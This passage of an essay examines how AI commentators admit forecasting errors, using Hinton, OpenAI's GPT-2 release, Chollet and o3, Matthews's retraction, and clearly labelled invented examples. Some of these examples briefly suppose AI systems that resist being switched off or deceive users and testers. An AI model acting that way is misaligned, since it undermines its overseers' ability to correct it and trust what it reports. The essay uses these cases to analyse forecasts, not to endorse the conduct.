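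The interviewer suggested that the same reasoning might apply across the economy. Hinton answered that it depends on whether demand is elastic. People don't call their phone company more often because calls are cheaper to answer, so he expects AI to replace everyone in call centres. The interviewer objected that companies using AI for simple requests now let their staff spend longer on difficult ones, much like what happened in radiology.

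Hinton's answer is the kind of repair Lakatos approved of, because it leads to a new prediction that employment will collapse in call centres but hold up in jobs where cheaper work creates more demand. The prediction would be easier to test if he named a year.

Radiology may also be a poor guide to what more powerful AI would do. Herpfer argues that when AI takes over one or two of a doctor's tasks, the doctor spends more time on the rest, as accountants moved into advisory work after spreadsheets took over their routine calculations. But he makes an exception for AI that can do every part of a job, which is the kind Hinton's most serious warnings are about.

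### A sceptic who blames the money

Sceptics make the same excuses when AI advances faster than they expected. An invented example is a sceptic who wrote in January 2025 that the methods behind chatbots had reached their limits, and predicted that at the end of 2026 AI systems would still be unable to finish a day's programming work without help. By the summer of 2026, they were doing so regularly. "I got this one wrong," he wrote, "but only because companies spent sums that nobody could have foreseen. The methods are still a dead end."

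He blames the spending as an outside shock, but his theory has implications for what spending could achieve. If the methods had reached their limits, more money shouldn't have bought much progress. The listener can also check whether the companies had announced their budgets before he wrote, and whether his opponents had predicted that the money would produce progress. If so, other people foresaw what he says nobody could have foreseen.

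How the sceptic has treated opponents' excuses may also be revealing. For example, a worried researcher may have expected rapid progress in 2023 and later blamed a chip shortage for the delay. If the sceptic mocked her for that, he can't fairly ask readers to excuse his own wrong forecast because chips turned out to be plentiful.

His excuse would be much better if he had argued in 2025 that progress was becoming too expensive to continue. A sudden surge in investment would then reasonably explain his error, and he could predict that progress will slow when the money runs out. A listener could ask him how much spending would have to fall and how soon the slowdown should follow.

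But he said the methods had reached their limits, and he should now be much less sure of it. Suppose he was 80% confident, and thought AI had a 10% chance of managing a day's programming by the end of 2026 if he was right and a 60% chance if he was wrong. His confidence should fall to 40% once AI does it. He may have other reasons for thinking fears of catastrophe are misplaced, but he can't rely on this one as much as he did in 2025.

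## Admitting to having been too cautious

A commentator whose warning did not come true can make a flattering concession by saying "I erred on the side of caution." She admits that she overestimated the danger, and she says she did so because she wanted to protect people, a motive most of them admire. Listeners can check her estimate against events, but they have only her word for the motive.

A commentator who says she was too cautious implies that the opposite mistake would have been worse, so she needn't promise to do anything differently. Her warning might instead have failed because she didn't read the research properly, or because she exaggerated, knowing that frightening posts get more readers, but admitting either would make people doubt her next warning.

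### Weaknesses that sound like strengths

Job applicants face a similar temptation when an interviewer asks about their greatest weakness. Sezer, Gino and Norton (2015), in *Humblebragging*, asked 122 students at an American university how they would answer. About 77% presented a good quality as a weakness. The most common were perfectionism (32.8% of all students) and working too hard (24.6%), and a few students said they were too fair or too honest. The other 23% admitted real faults, such as procrastination or poor organisation.

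The researchers also asked the students why they would answer that way. Of those who disguised a strength as a weakness, 66% gave strategic reasons, such as wanting to get hired, compared with 7% of those who named a real weakness. Two research assistants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they would want to hire each person based on the answers. Disguised strengths received an average rating of 3.03, and real weaknesses 3.93. Two assistants are a poor substitute for employers, and none of the students was applying for a job, so the study is better evidence of what people say than of how interviewers respond.

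A humblebrag is a boast masked by a complaint or a show of humility. In one of the nine studies in the journal version of *Humblebragging* (Sezer, Gino and Norton, 2017), a woman asked students in coffee shops to sign a petition for a food truck. When she told them that she had got her dream internship and funding to travel to Paris, 85.7% signed. When she added, "Ugh it's so hard to decide which one to choose," only 64.9% did.

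In an online experiment, 403 people rated the writers of short messages on seven-point scales. Writers of plain boasts averaged 3.79 for liking and 4.56 for competence, while humblebraggers averaged 3.18 and 3.93. Humblebraggers also seemed less sincere, which Sezer and colleagues think explains their lower ratings for liking and competence. People still expect the tactic to work. When asked to pick a message that would win both sympathy and admiration, half of participants chose a humblebrag over a plain boast or a plain complaint. But people who read these messages liked the humblebragger least.

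Since 2023, researchers have alleged that several of Gino's other papers contain falsified data, which she denies. Her collaborators report who handled the data in their joint papers on a website called Many Co-Authors. Sezer and Norton both state there that she collected none of the data for the nine journal studies. The site does not check collaborators' answers, and Sezer's and Norton's do not cover the interview study.

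Listeners may be kinder to a commentator who says she was too cautious, because she usually admits a real mistake as well as claiming a virtue. The experiments on humblebragging mostly tested strangers' reactions to one-line boasts. Sezer and colleagues suggest that friends might react less harshly and that a humblebrag might be more credible from someone of high status. A well-known commentator has some status, and her regular readers are somewhat like friends.

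An admission can irritate a listener and still be true. About a third of the students who disguised a strength as a weakness seemed to be answering honestly. Some commentators really were too cautious, just as some people really are perfectionists.

### When most warnings should come to nothing

The best defence of the admission is that missing a catastrophe does more harm than raising a false alarm. Suppose it does 20 times as much harm, people act on every warning, and acting prevents the catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is p and a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 20p from staying silent and 1 − p from warning. Warning has the lower expected harm when 20p is more than 1 − p, which is when p is above 1/21, or about 4.8%.

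If she issues twenty warnings about unrelated dangers, each with a 5% chance of being real, then on average one is real and nineteen are false alarms. The false alarms do 19 units of harm in total, while staying silent would have led to 20. She is therefore right to issue all twenty, and mocking her if they all turn out to be false alarms, which has a 36% chance of happening, would be criticising a sensible policy.

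If a commentator gave each danger a 5% chance, she has nothing to apologise for. Her admission makes sense only if she said or implied that the danger was more likely than it was, and she can't excuse that by saying that a missed danger does more harm than a false alarm. That difference affects what people should do about a danger, not how probable it is. If she said 90% to make people act, she misinformed them, even if acting was wise.

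About eighteen of every twenty claims a commentator makes with 90% confidence should come true. Most commentators on AI risk warn of only one catastrophe, but a single failed prediction is informative too. Suppose a listener thought the true chance of a disaster by the end of 2025 was equally likely to be 90% or 5%. If the year ends without a disaster, he should lower his probability that the true chance was 90% from 50% to about 10%.

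A listener can ask a commentator who admits to having been too cautious how likely she now thinks catastrophe is. Suppose she lowers her estimate from 90% to 5%. If her main conclusion was that catastrophe is likely, she has given it up, even if calling herself "too cautious" makes the error sound flattering. If her main conclusion was only that governments should prepare, it may still hold, because 5% is still just high enough to justify preparing.

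#### Whether she counted both costs

Her earlier statements should show whether she was weighing unequal costs at the time. A sentence like "I think this is unlikely, but it would be so bad that we should prepare" is good evidence that she was. If she wrote that disaster was nearly certain, and mentioned the cost of staying silent only after the disaster failed to happen, she is probably justifying her mistake after the fact.

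A commentator can also easily underestimate the harm a false alarm does. People may give up a useful technology, governments may pass laws that are hard to repeal, and listeners may ignore the next warning. If these effects make a false alarm four times as harmful as she assumed, a missed catastrophe is only 5 times as harmful as a false alarm. The threshold for issuing a warning then rises to a probability of 1/6, or about 17%, so her warnings about 5% risks would no longer be worth issuing.

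When the catastrophe is human extinction, people can reasonably seem to judge missing it as almost any number of times worse than a false alarm. If they judge it 1,000 times worse, a warning is justified once the risk exceeds about 0.1%. Even the median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, who put the risk at 0.12%, would then have grounds to sound the alarm. A listener can therefore learn very little from such a warning about how likely the speaker thinks the danger is, and has to ask for a probability.

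### "The right mistake"

Political experts used this defence long before the current debate on AI. Tetlock listed it as one of seven excuses and heard it from both left and right. *Ignore confident forecasters* (2007), the Long Now Foundation's summary of one of his talks, describes how advisers explained away their failure to foresee Gorbachev's rise and the collapse of the Soviet Union. Tetlock called their way of thinking an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", meaning they learned nothing, whatever happened. He saw the same pattern among experts on the Iraq War, some of whom called their error "the right mistake to make under the circumstances".

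An analyst who overestimated the Soviet threat could say that underestimating it would have been far more dangerous. If that is fair, an ordinary accuracy score penalizes him too heavily, because it counts errors in both directions equally. Tetlock therefore tried adjusting the scores to allow for such claims. Collins reports that none of the adjustments closed the gap between the hedgehogs and the more accurate foxes.

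LeCompte notes that extreme optimists, who expected too much change for the better, hurt the hedgehogs' average, as did extreme pessimists. Making allowance for predicting too many disasters doesn't excuse the optimists' errors. Tetlock's result is about groups, so it doesn't rule out that a particular expert made a reasonable trade-off, but it suggests that experts in general use the excuse of caution more often than they should.

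A commentator who accepts that she was too cautious may simply resolve to warn less often. She will then raise fewer false alarms but miss more real dangers. In *How to Win at Forecasting*, Tetlock (2012) asked whether people could learn from history in a way that reduces both kinds of error, instead of just avoiding the most recent one. To reduce both, she would have to get better at telling real dangers from imaginary ones. A listener can ask her which evidence misled her and what she would now look for before raising the alarm.

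### OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a user's text with plausible paragraphs. OpenAI published only a small version at first, because it feared people would use the full model to produce misleading news stories, impersonate others online and generate spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) reports that by then it cost about $20 to train a similar model from scratch, and that much larger models were openly available.

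OpenAI could defend its caution better than many who use this excuse. When it announced that it would withhold the full version of GPT-2, it called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure it was right, which is a much weaker claim than a 90% chance of disaster. Outside researchers had to wait nine months to study the full model, and critics accused the company of seeking publicity. It is hard to say what the delay achieved. The lack of misuse could mean that the delay gave people time to prepare, or that GPT-2 was never good enough to do much harm.

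#### What Jack Clark conceded

Jack Clark, who worked on policy at OpenAI in 2019 and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, published a retrospective on the decision in June 2024. He borrowed a lesson from financial trading, that someone can be right about what will happen and still be unlikely to get the timing right. He went beyond this ordinary excuse about timing by adding that people who forecast AI's harms also have a poor record of judging how widespread and severe they will be. He called this a big problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify present policies.

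The forum post *GPT2, Five Years On* quotes his conclusions. He had come to think that "a little goes a long way" in policy. He thought it better to promote a couple of ideas that would be good in any future than to bet on ideas designed for only one, especially if the bet depended on a very confident model of the risk. He also observed that risk-focused proposals tend to give a regulator a great deal of power, and that governments are reluctant to give power back.

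These conclusions weaken the case for laws that give a new agency sweeping powers to prevent a specific disaster. Such a law is worth having only if the disaster is reasonably likely and the law does little harm if the forecast is wrong. Clark had lost confidence in such forecasts, and he was now considering a harm from false alarms that worried commentators often leave out. If someone's main conclusion were that governments should pass such laws soon, the same concession would undermine it.

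Clark's reasons for wanting governments to monitor AI were largely unaffected. OpenAI's 2019 announcement had already asked governments to track AI's capabilities and its effects on society. If nobody can predict when harm will come or how bad it will be, there is more reason to watch for it. A commenter on *GPT2, Five Years On*, who appears to be Clark, makes nearly the same argument. He wrote that disputes over AI policy often rest on different assumptions about how fast particular abilities will improve, so it is useful in any future to have more people tracking that progress, including people with links to governments.

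Clark has continued to worry about AI since then. His later essay "Eschatological AI Policy Is Very Difficult", in *Import AI 410*, discussed people who go into AI policy because they believe that powerful AI could literally end the world. In October 2025, he wrote in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* that he was deeply afraid of where the technology was heading, and he encouraged the public to make AI companies share more data about its effects. That request fits the lesson he drew from GPT-2, because the data would be useful whether or not his fears prove justified.

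In the retrospective, Clark criticised a way of arguing for regulation that many people who share his worries still use, and he gave reasons that his opponents could quote against him. His admission therefore went further than the flattering claim that OpenAI had cared too much about safety.

### Sceptics who were too careful

Sceptics make this kind of admission too, and the virtue they claim is a high standard of evidence. In an invented example, a sceptic writes in 2024 that AI systems cannot find serious security flaws in software without expert help, and that companies' claims otherwise are marketing. By 2026, independent testers have confirmed that AI systems can do this. "My mistake was being too scrupulous," he writes. "I was so determined not to spread hype that I waited for proof."

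The listener can check what the sceptic said while he was waiting for evidence. Someone with high standards of evidence and no good evidence should say "I don't know yet". This sceptic confidently said that the systems couldn't do it, with little evidence. His high standards would excuse him for being slow to accept that they could, but not for making that claim.

The companies' announcements also gave him some evidence before the independent tests, even if the companies tended to exaggerate. Suppose he initially gave a 20% chance that AI systems could find such flaws, and thought companies would announce the ability 90% of the time if the systems had it and 30% of the time if they didn't. His distrust of the companies was a good reason not to raise his estimate to 90% after an announcement, but he should still have more than doubled it, to about 43%.

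It also matters whether the commentator was equally strict about claims he liked. If he dismissed a company's report that its system had found dangerous flaws, but repeated the same company's assurance that its safeguards worked, he applied his high standard only to bad news. Searching his old posts for both kinds of claim should settle this and takes no technical knowledge.

"Careful" means opposite things in the two camps. The worried commentator was careful to avoid a disaster and so risked believing in dangers that weren't real, while the sceptic was careful to avoid false beliefs and so risked ignoring real dangers. If a missed catastrophe is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a 5% chance of catastrophe is enough to justify a warning, and waiting for proof is the more reckless policy.

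How much his admission matters depends on how he used the claim. If he mentioned software flaws only as an example of companies exaggerating, he has lost an example. But if he told readers that AI was safe because it couldn't attack computer systems without expert help, he has lost one of his reasons for dismissing the danger, and he should say how worried he is now that he knows it can.

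## Admissions with conditions, qualifiers and redefined terms

A commentator can admit an error and protect her conclusion in the same sentence. If she says "I was wrong about that, if the results hold up", she has conceded nothing unless somebody confirms the results. The condition may be an evasion, or it may just be accurate. Such admissions commonly take four forms, and a listener can check each in a different way.

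| What the commentator says | What the listener checks |
|---|---|
| "If these results hold up, I was wrong." | Who will check the results, and by when |
| "I was wrong about that, but the argument stands." | Whether she published the remaining argument before the admission |
| "I was wrong about planners, but this system isn't really a planner." | Whether her definition is older than the result |
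| "I should have put it more carefully." | Whether her audience ever received the careful version |

### "If I was wrong"

A good condition specifies a test, someone to carry it out and a date. Some conditions are already settled, as when a commentator says "if the reports are accurate" about reports already available to her. Others, such as "if the system truly understands what it is doing", can never be settled.

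Even a good condition should affect what the commentator believes now. Suppose a sceptic is 80% sure that AI systems can't plan more than a few steps ahead, and a laboratory reports a system that can. "If an independent team repeats this, I was wrong," he says. He adds that his confidence would then fall to 10%, and that the team has an even chance of succeeding. Because success and failure are equally likely, his present confidence should be the average of his confidence after each. Even if a failure made him certain, that average would be only 55%. To stay at 80%, he would have to put the team's chance of success at about 22% or less.

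### "But the argument stands"

The argument that a commentator still relies on after an admission must have been published before it. MIRI's position in its dispute with Barnett passes this test. Bensinger admitted that AI had become good with language earlier than he expected, but he could still rely on the distinction between understanding and caring, which Soares had published seven years before. An argument that first appears alongside an admission may also be sound, but critics haven't had a chance to answer it.

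### "Not really an X"

People can tighten a definition to deny that something has happened, or loosen it to claim that it has. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with the breadth and flexibility of human intelligence. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say that people who announce its arrival have loosened the definition. As evidence, they cite older definitions, including one from 2007 that describes intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments.

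That definition is old enough to pass the test, and it supports their point that high scores on particular benchmarks are not enough. It gives less support to their objection that current systems only produce "statistical approximations" of intelligence, because it concerns what a system achieves, not how. A listener should also check which definition the commentator herself used, since in a field with many definitions she can usually find an old one that suits her.

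### "I should have put it more carefully"

Suppose a worried commentator wrote in a book that the chance of catastrophe this century was about 10%, but told two million people on television, "We are all going to die." She now says that she should have put it more carefully. Readers of the book can accept this as a correction of her wording, but most of her audience never saw the book. They heard that catastrophe was certain, so for them 10% is a different conclusion, and she ought to make the correction on television too.

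Barnett made a smaller admission, that his wording had been careless. He had distinguished between understanding human values, specifying them and caring about them in the post his critics read, though he could have made the distinction harder to miss.

### The deletion test

A quick way to test whether a qualifier matters is to remove it and ask whether the author would still accept the sentence. A sceptic who grants that chatbots reason, "if reasoning just means getting the right answer", probably wouldn't accept "chatbots reason" on its own. His concession depends on the qualifier, so the listener should examine the qualifier next. If he would accept the shorter sentence, the qualifier made little difference, though the point he conceded may still be peripheral to his main claims.

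Asking the author directly is best. Otherwise, the listener can look for a place where he made the same admission without the qualifier or denied the unqualified version.

The test is misleading when a claim was conditional from the start. Suppose a sceptic wrote in 2021 that language models would stay bad at arithmetic unless they could use a calculator. When models with calculators do well, he says, "They can do arithmetic, with a calculator." He wouldn't accept the sentence without "with a calculator", and he shouldn't, because that condition was part of his original claim.

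Asking whether someone would sign the admission without its qualifier also fails as a test when the qualifier is true and important. A doctor who once denied that AI could recognise skin cancer might concede that it can, "from good photographs". If AI fails on bad photographs, deleting the qualifier would make her admission less accurate. If she refuses to sign the shorter sentence, that is only a reason to check whether the qualifier is true and when she first used it.

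### What a full apology contains

Apologies raise similar problems, and philosophers have studied them in more detail. In *I was wrong* (2008), Nick Smith described a "categorical apology", an ideal to compare real apologies with. Murphy's review of Smith's second book on the subject, *Justice Through Apologies*, lists eleven elements of this ideal. They include establishing what happened, naming each harm and the principle it violated, accepting blame, committing to reform and offering redress. Few real apologies contain all eleven, and Smith accepts that many wrongs don't require them.

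Smith (2013), in *Just Apologies*, offers a shorter list of questions, several of which also apply to admissions of error. Did the speaker explain what she did in enough detail? Did she accept blame, or only express sympathy? Did she avoid passing it off as an accident? Did she say why it was wrong? "I'm sorry if anyone was misled" fails all of these tests. A commentator who passes would say which claim was false and what was wrong with her reasoning.

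People seem to notice the difference between expressing sympathy and accepting blame. Smith cites an experiment by the legal scholar Jennifer Robbennolt on whether people would accept a settlement offer after a full apology, a partial one or none. The full apology accepted responsibility, while the partial one only expressed sympathy.

| | Would accept | Would reject | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No apology | 52% | 43% | 5% |
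| Partial apology | 35% | 25% | 40% |
| Full apology | 73% | 13–14% | 13–14% |

After the partial apology, fewer people accepted, fewer rejected, and far more were undecided. A reviewer of *I Was Wrong* similarly doubted that many people are fooled when a celebrity says "I'm sorry people were offended." But Smith also cites a 2009 study in which 45% of customers withdrew their complaints after an electronic apology and only 23% after an offer of cash. The researchers considered these apologies "cheap talk". Some customers may have recognized this and decided that the complaint wasn't worth pursuing.

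Smith's ideal concerns wrongs done to people, and a mistaken forecast may wrong nobody. An apology can also meet every condition on his list when the error was peripheral. The commentator who apologised for misjudging a model's release date could explain exactly how she got it wrong, accept all the blame and write to everyone who relied on her forecast, without affecting the support for her warning about catastrophe.

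### Grading each sentence separately

An admission often comes with a claim that benefits the speaker, and listeners may believe the claim because the admission seems honest. The US Supreme Court considered such a confession in 1994. Police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a car driven by Reginald Harris. He told a federal agent that he was transporting the cocaine and that it belonged to a man named Williamson. Harris refused to testify at Williamson's trial, so the judge let the agent repeat what Harris had said, and Williamson was convicted.

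American courts usually exclude second-hand statements, but they make an exception for a statement so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would make it only if he believed it. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the US Supreme Court limited the exception to the specific remarks that damage the speaker. Harris, who had been caught with cocaine in his car, told an investigator that he was transporting it for Williamson. His admission that he knew about the cocaine qualified for the exception. His remarks about Williamson did little to incriminate Harris himself, and might have shortened his sentence by making him look like a minor figure.

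Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that "one of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth". Harris had already done so in his first account, in which he admitted carrying the drugs but also described a delivery to a dumpster that he later said he had made up. The Court sent the case back so that a lower court could examine his statements one by one, and did not decide whether he was lying about Williamson.

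A listener can judge each claim in a commentator's admission separately, as a court would, and can also accept a claim in part, which a court can't. "I was wrong about how fast AI would learn to program, but my critics now accept my main argument" contains a concession and a boast. The concession is probably sincere because it does the speaker no good. It is no evidence for the boast, which the listener can check by reading the critics.

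Anyone judging an admission should still read all of it first. O'Connor pointed out that a harmless-sounding remark such as "Sam and I went to Joe's house" can be incriminating if Sam and Joe were part of a conspiracy. Similarly, "I relied on the 2021 survey" is a serious admission if the commentator's whole case came from that survey and it has since been retracted.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by three other justices, thought that none of Harris's statements qualified. The police had caught him with the drugs, so he had little to lose by admitting it, and he had mixed his admissions with attempts to shift the blame. A commentator whose forecast has failed in public also has little to lose by admitting it. Listeners learn almost nothing new from her admission, and it deserves little credit as a sign of candour.

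### François Chollet and o3

The AI researcher François Chollet has argued that scaling up large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, will not produce AGI. This claim is about methods, but it can support scepticism about catastrophe, because a system that can't cope with anything new seems less likely to escape human control.

Chollet created ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles made of small grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of one grid changing into another, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need very little knowledge, and Chollet said ordinary people scored about 85%. LLMs did badly, which he took as evidence that they mostly retrieve memorised solutions.

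#### What he had said before

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Chollet in June 2024 in *Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. Chollet doubted that an LLM would reach 80% on the puzzles within a year. He said he would change his mind about LLMs if he saw many cases of a model adapting to truly new tasks "on the fly". When Patel asked whether 80% would mean AI was on track for AGI, Chollet answered "Quite possibly, yes", but added that he would want the model not to have been trained in anticipation of the test.

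He also distinguished frozen models, which learn nothing from the task, from models that adapt while working on it. One small LLM had reached 35% by retraining on each puzzle. Without that step, he said, such models scored 1% or 2%.

Patel replied that many people who believed in scaling agreed that models needed to adapt in this way, but thought the ability would be fairly easy to add. Chollet disagreed, saying that it was "not a straightforward thing" and that "it is everything."

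#### What he granted

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced results for a new system, o3. It scored 75.7% on a set of 100 puzzles kept off the internet, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. The best GPT model had scored 5%. Chollet responded in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by ARC Prize, the organisation he had co-founded to run a competition based on the puzzles. The table compares five of his claims with the June 2024 interview.

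| December 2024 | June 2024 | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| o3 can adapt to tasks it has never seen | This would change his mind about LLMs | A major concession |
| o3 works by using an LLM to search for a solution, unlike earlier LLMs | He separated frozen models from adapting ones | The distinction is old, but he was guessing how o3 worked |
| Simply scaling up the older models would not have achieved this | He said the same | Needs its own evidence |
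| o3 is not AGI | A score of 80% might mean AI was on track for AGI | Consistent, since being on track is not the same as arriving |
| OpenAI had trained this o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles | He wanted training that did not anticipate the test | A true qualifier, and an old one |

The first claim passes the deletion test. In one sentence, Chollet wrote that o3 fixes "the fundamental limitation of the LLM paradigm" through a search guided by an LLM. Elsewhere in the post, he wrote without a qualifier that OpenAI's o series of models fixes the problem. He also wrote, "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3."

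He could easily have dismissed the result by pointing to the training puzzles, because he had named that condition in June. He disclosed them and said that ARC Prize had not yet tested a version of o3 without this training, but he still called the result "a genuine breakthrough". This makes it harder to read the rest of his post as an attempt to avoid conceding.

Chollet's classification of o3 is less secure, because OpenAI had not published the details and he acknowledged that he could only speculate about them. If o3 turned out to be an ordinary LLM that had learned to write out longer reasoning, his distinction would have to rest on how it behaved rather than on the search he described. He had previously recommended combining deep learning with a search for programs as the best path to AGI, but he listed two ways o3 differed from what he had meant. Its "programs" were instructions in ordinary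 language, which a computer couldn't run and check directly, and it depended on examples of reasoning labelled by human experts.

To support his claim about scaling, he pointed out that GPT models had taken four years to go from 0% to 5%. That is decent evidence that the older approach wasn't working on these puzzles, but it doesn't support his side of the June disagreement with Patel about how hard the missing ability would be to add. A system with that ability appeared within six months, which suggests that the ability was easier to add than he thought.

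Chollet's main conclusion, that scaling alone will not produce AGI, therefore still held as he had worded it. But anyone who had used it to argue that AGI was far away now had a much weaker case, because the ability that LLMs had lacked was no longer missing. Chollet seems to have drawn a similar lesson, since in 2025 he shortened his forecast for AGI from about ten years to about five.

#### What he has said since

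In June 2024, Chollet said that scaling up deep learning would not lead to AGI. After o3, he narrowed his criticism to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), he claimed that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". The earlier claim also covered o3, which is a deep learning model, so the newer one rules out less.

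Chollet has used the distinction between LLMs and o3 consistently. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the puzzles, pretrained models scored 0% and adapting systems such as o3 scored 1% to 2%. He kept o3 separate from LLMs despite its low score, which would have looked like further evidence against LLMs if he had counted it as one. In December he had expected o3 to score under 30% on the harder puzzles. That forecast looks right, although the version OpenAI released was not the one ARC Prize had first tested.

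The forum post *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* supports Chollet's view with a 2025 survey of 475 AI experts, 76% of whom thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely to yield AGI. By then o3 was arguably a current approach, so the figure doesn't show how many of the experts shared his narrower doubt about pretraining.

The Decoder also reported that Chollet was preparing a third set of tests for 2026, on whether AI can set and pursue its own goals in interactive environments. In 2024 he wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. That standard is older than the new tests, so he can fairly use it to deny that a system that does well on them is AGI, as long as somebody can still create such tasks.

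Other people can also remove Chollet's qualifiers. In October 2026, Afifi-Sabet's article *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* revived Chollet's 2024 remark that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. The article attributes to him a "steadfast belief" that LLMs will not bring AGI any closer, and leaves out his response to o3. Even in June 2024, Chollet had answered "I think so" when Patel suggested that LLMs covered the earliest part of the range between pattern matching and general intelligence.

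### A worried commentator redefines a planner

Commentators who expect catastrophe can redefine their terms too. In an invented example, a researcher wrote in 2021 that any AI system able to plan would resist being switched off, and this was her main reason for expecting catastrophe. In 2024, testers interrupted a system in the middle of 200 planning tasks, and it never resisted. "I was wrong about how today's systems would behave," she wrote, "but they aren't really planners. They only imitate plans that people have written."

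The first sentence is a concession about current systems. The second protects her main conclusion, so a listener should check how she defined "planner" in her 2021 essay. If she defined it as a system that keeps its own goal from one task to the next, the tests did not contradict her, because the tested system received a new goal each time. But if her example of a planner there was a program that books holidays, she has narrowed the term since the tests.

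The essay may be too vague to settle whether the system counted as a planner. That limits how far her confidence should fall, but it should still fall. Suppose she was 80% sure that planners resist being switched off, and on a fair reading of the essay there was a 70% chance that systems like this one counted as planners. If she was right about planners, the system could have failed to resist only by not being one. The probability that she was right and the system wasn't a planner was 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24. If she was wrong, assume that no system would have resisted, which adds 0.20. Her confidence should therefore fall to 0.24 ÷ 0.44, or about 55%.

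She also has to apply the new definition to evidence that supports her view. If she wrote in 2023 that a chatbot's plan to deceive a user was an early sign of the danger, she was treating a similar system as a planner. She can withdraw that example or accept that the 2024 tests count against her. She should say what a real planner would have to do, so that readers can recognise one before they know whether it resists.

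## Checking what changed after the admission

If a commentator has lost a reason for her conclusion, some of what she says and does afterwards should change. Checking this takes patience but almost no technical knowledge. For example, a reader might see that she put the chance of catastrophe at 40% last year and puts it at 10% now, or that she has stopped telling students to drop out and work on AI safety.

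| What to compare | A change that would fit a serious concession | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | Her estimate of catastrophe falls from 40% to 10% | She now counts only extinction as a catastrophe |
| Dates | Her forecast moves from 2027 to 2035 | New limits on the supply of chips |
| Advice | She stops telling students to drop out | Parents complained |
| Alliances | She no longer signs her old group's open letters | A personal quarrel |
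| Time and money | She leaves her job at a safety organisation | A better offer |

It helps to decide what ought to change before looking, because otherwise almost any change will seem like enough. A commentator whose estimate should fall from 29.5% to 25.5% has no reason to change jobs. But if it should fall from 27.5% to 7.5%, she should give at least some explanation if she goes on exactly as before.

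### How long to wait

A commentator can restate her probability on the day she makes the admission, and if she doesn't, someone can ask her to. Advice takes longer to check because she may go months without giving any, and changing jobs could reasonably take a year.

The next occasion when the commentator's old belief would have affected what she says matters more than any fixed period. For Hinton, that occasion came seven months after his first admission about radiologists, when he predicted that AI would replace many other jobs. For someone who has conceded that training doesn't teach AI systems to deceive, it might be the next report of a system lying to its testers. If she says the report describes exactly what she always warned about and doesn't mention her concession, the concession probably had little effect on her.

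The disadvantage of waiting several years is that other events will have influenced her by then. Outside events influenced some participants in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk in only eight weeks.

### When nothing changes

It is often reasonable for a commentator to act the same way after admitting an error. The conceded point may have mattered little to her conclusion, or her other reasons may be enough to support it. Decisions also tend to depend on whether a probability is above some threshold. If her threshold for warning people about a catastrophe is about 5%, she would be right to keep warning them even if her estimate fell from 40% to 6%. But she should publish the new figure and stop saying that catastrophe is likely.

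An unchanged position is more telling when a commentator has given up a point she once called decisive. Suppose a campaigner wrote in 2023, "I want a ban on new AI systems only because training teaches them to deceive us." In 2026 she concedes that training doesn't do this, and a year later she is still campaigning for the same ban. She may have had other reasons in 2023 and left them out, or she may have found new ones since. A listener can ask her which. Listeners should ask the same question of a sceptic who promised to support regulation once AI could work unsupervised for a day, then admits that it can but still opposes every bill.

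### From dismissal to concern

In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews went to a conference of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. He knew them mainly for funding malaria nets and campaigning against cages for hens, but most of the people he met wanted to talk about AI. He wrote in Vox that speculative worries about a technology that didn't exist were distracting them from people and animals they could help.

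Matthews retracted this in May 2026. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, he wrote, "I was wrong to dismiss it," and named two habits of thought that had misled him. He had assumed that if AI were so important, computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it. He now thinks such institutions are worse at prediction than he believed, or less interested in it. He had also distrusted anything that sounded like futurism. He could take self-driving cars seriously because companies were testing them, but a machine that could outsmart people took too much imagination.

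Some of his judgements have changed accordingly. He now trusts the people who predicted powerful AI over a decade ago "much, much more", partly because their recent forecasts have done well. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and Matthews says the actual figure is on course to reach $650–700 billion. He is extremely sceptical of predictions that the economy will grow by 30% a year, but in 2015 he would have dismissed the idea outright. He still doesn't expect AI-run robot factories in the desert any time soon.

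Matthews's admission removes the main support for his 2015 article, but it doesn't show how dangerous he thinks AI is. He gives no probability of catastrophe, and he says his mistake wasn't that he disagreed with the worried researchers about exactly how dangerous AI is. Those researchers also disagreed about that among themselves.

#### Right about progress, perhaps not about risk

One reader replied to Matthews with a similar admission. The reader had considered AI unimportant and had thought it ludicrously optimistic to forecast human-level AI by 2047. They now granted that the safety community had been right about AI progress and, if anything, had underestimated its speed. They added that whether the community had done much to reduce the risk was a different debate.

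People who objected to spending charitable money on AI safety argued that powerful AI was too far off to matter and, separately, that the work wouldn't make much difference. The reader gave up the first argument and left the second open. Another sceptic in the same discussion relied mainly on the second, arguing that AI companies would have done much of the research anyway because customers want reliable products. A donor who gives up only the first argument could consistently keep buying malaria nets instead of funding AI safety.

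A good record of predicting the speed of AI progress doesn't establish that it will end in catastrophe. Someone could have predicted every advance since 2015 and still be wrong about whether people will keep control of the resulting AI.

#### Borretti's topic-by-topic account

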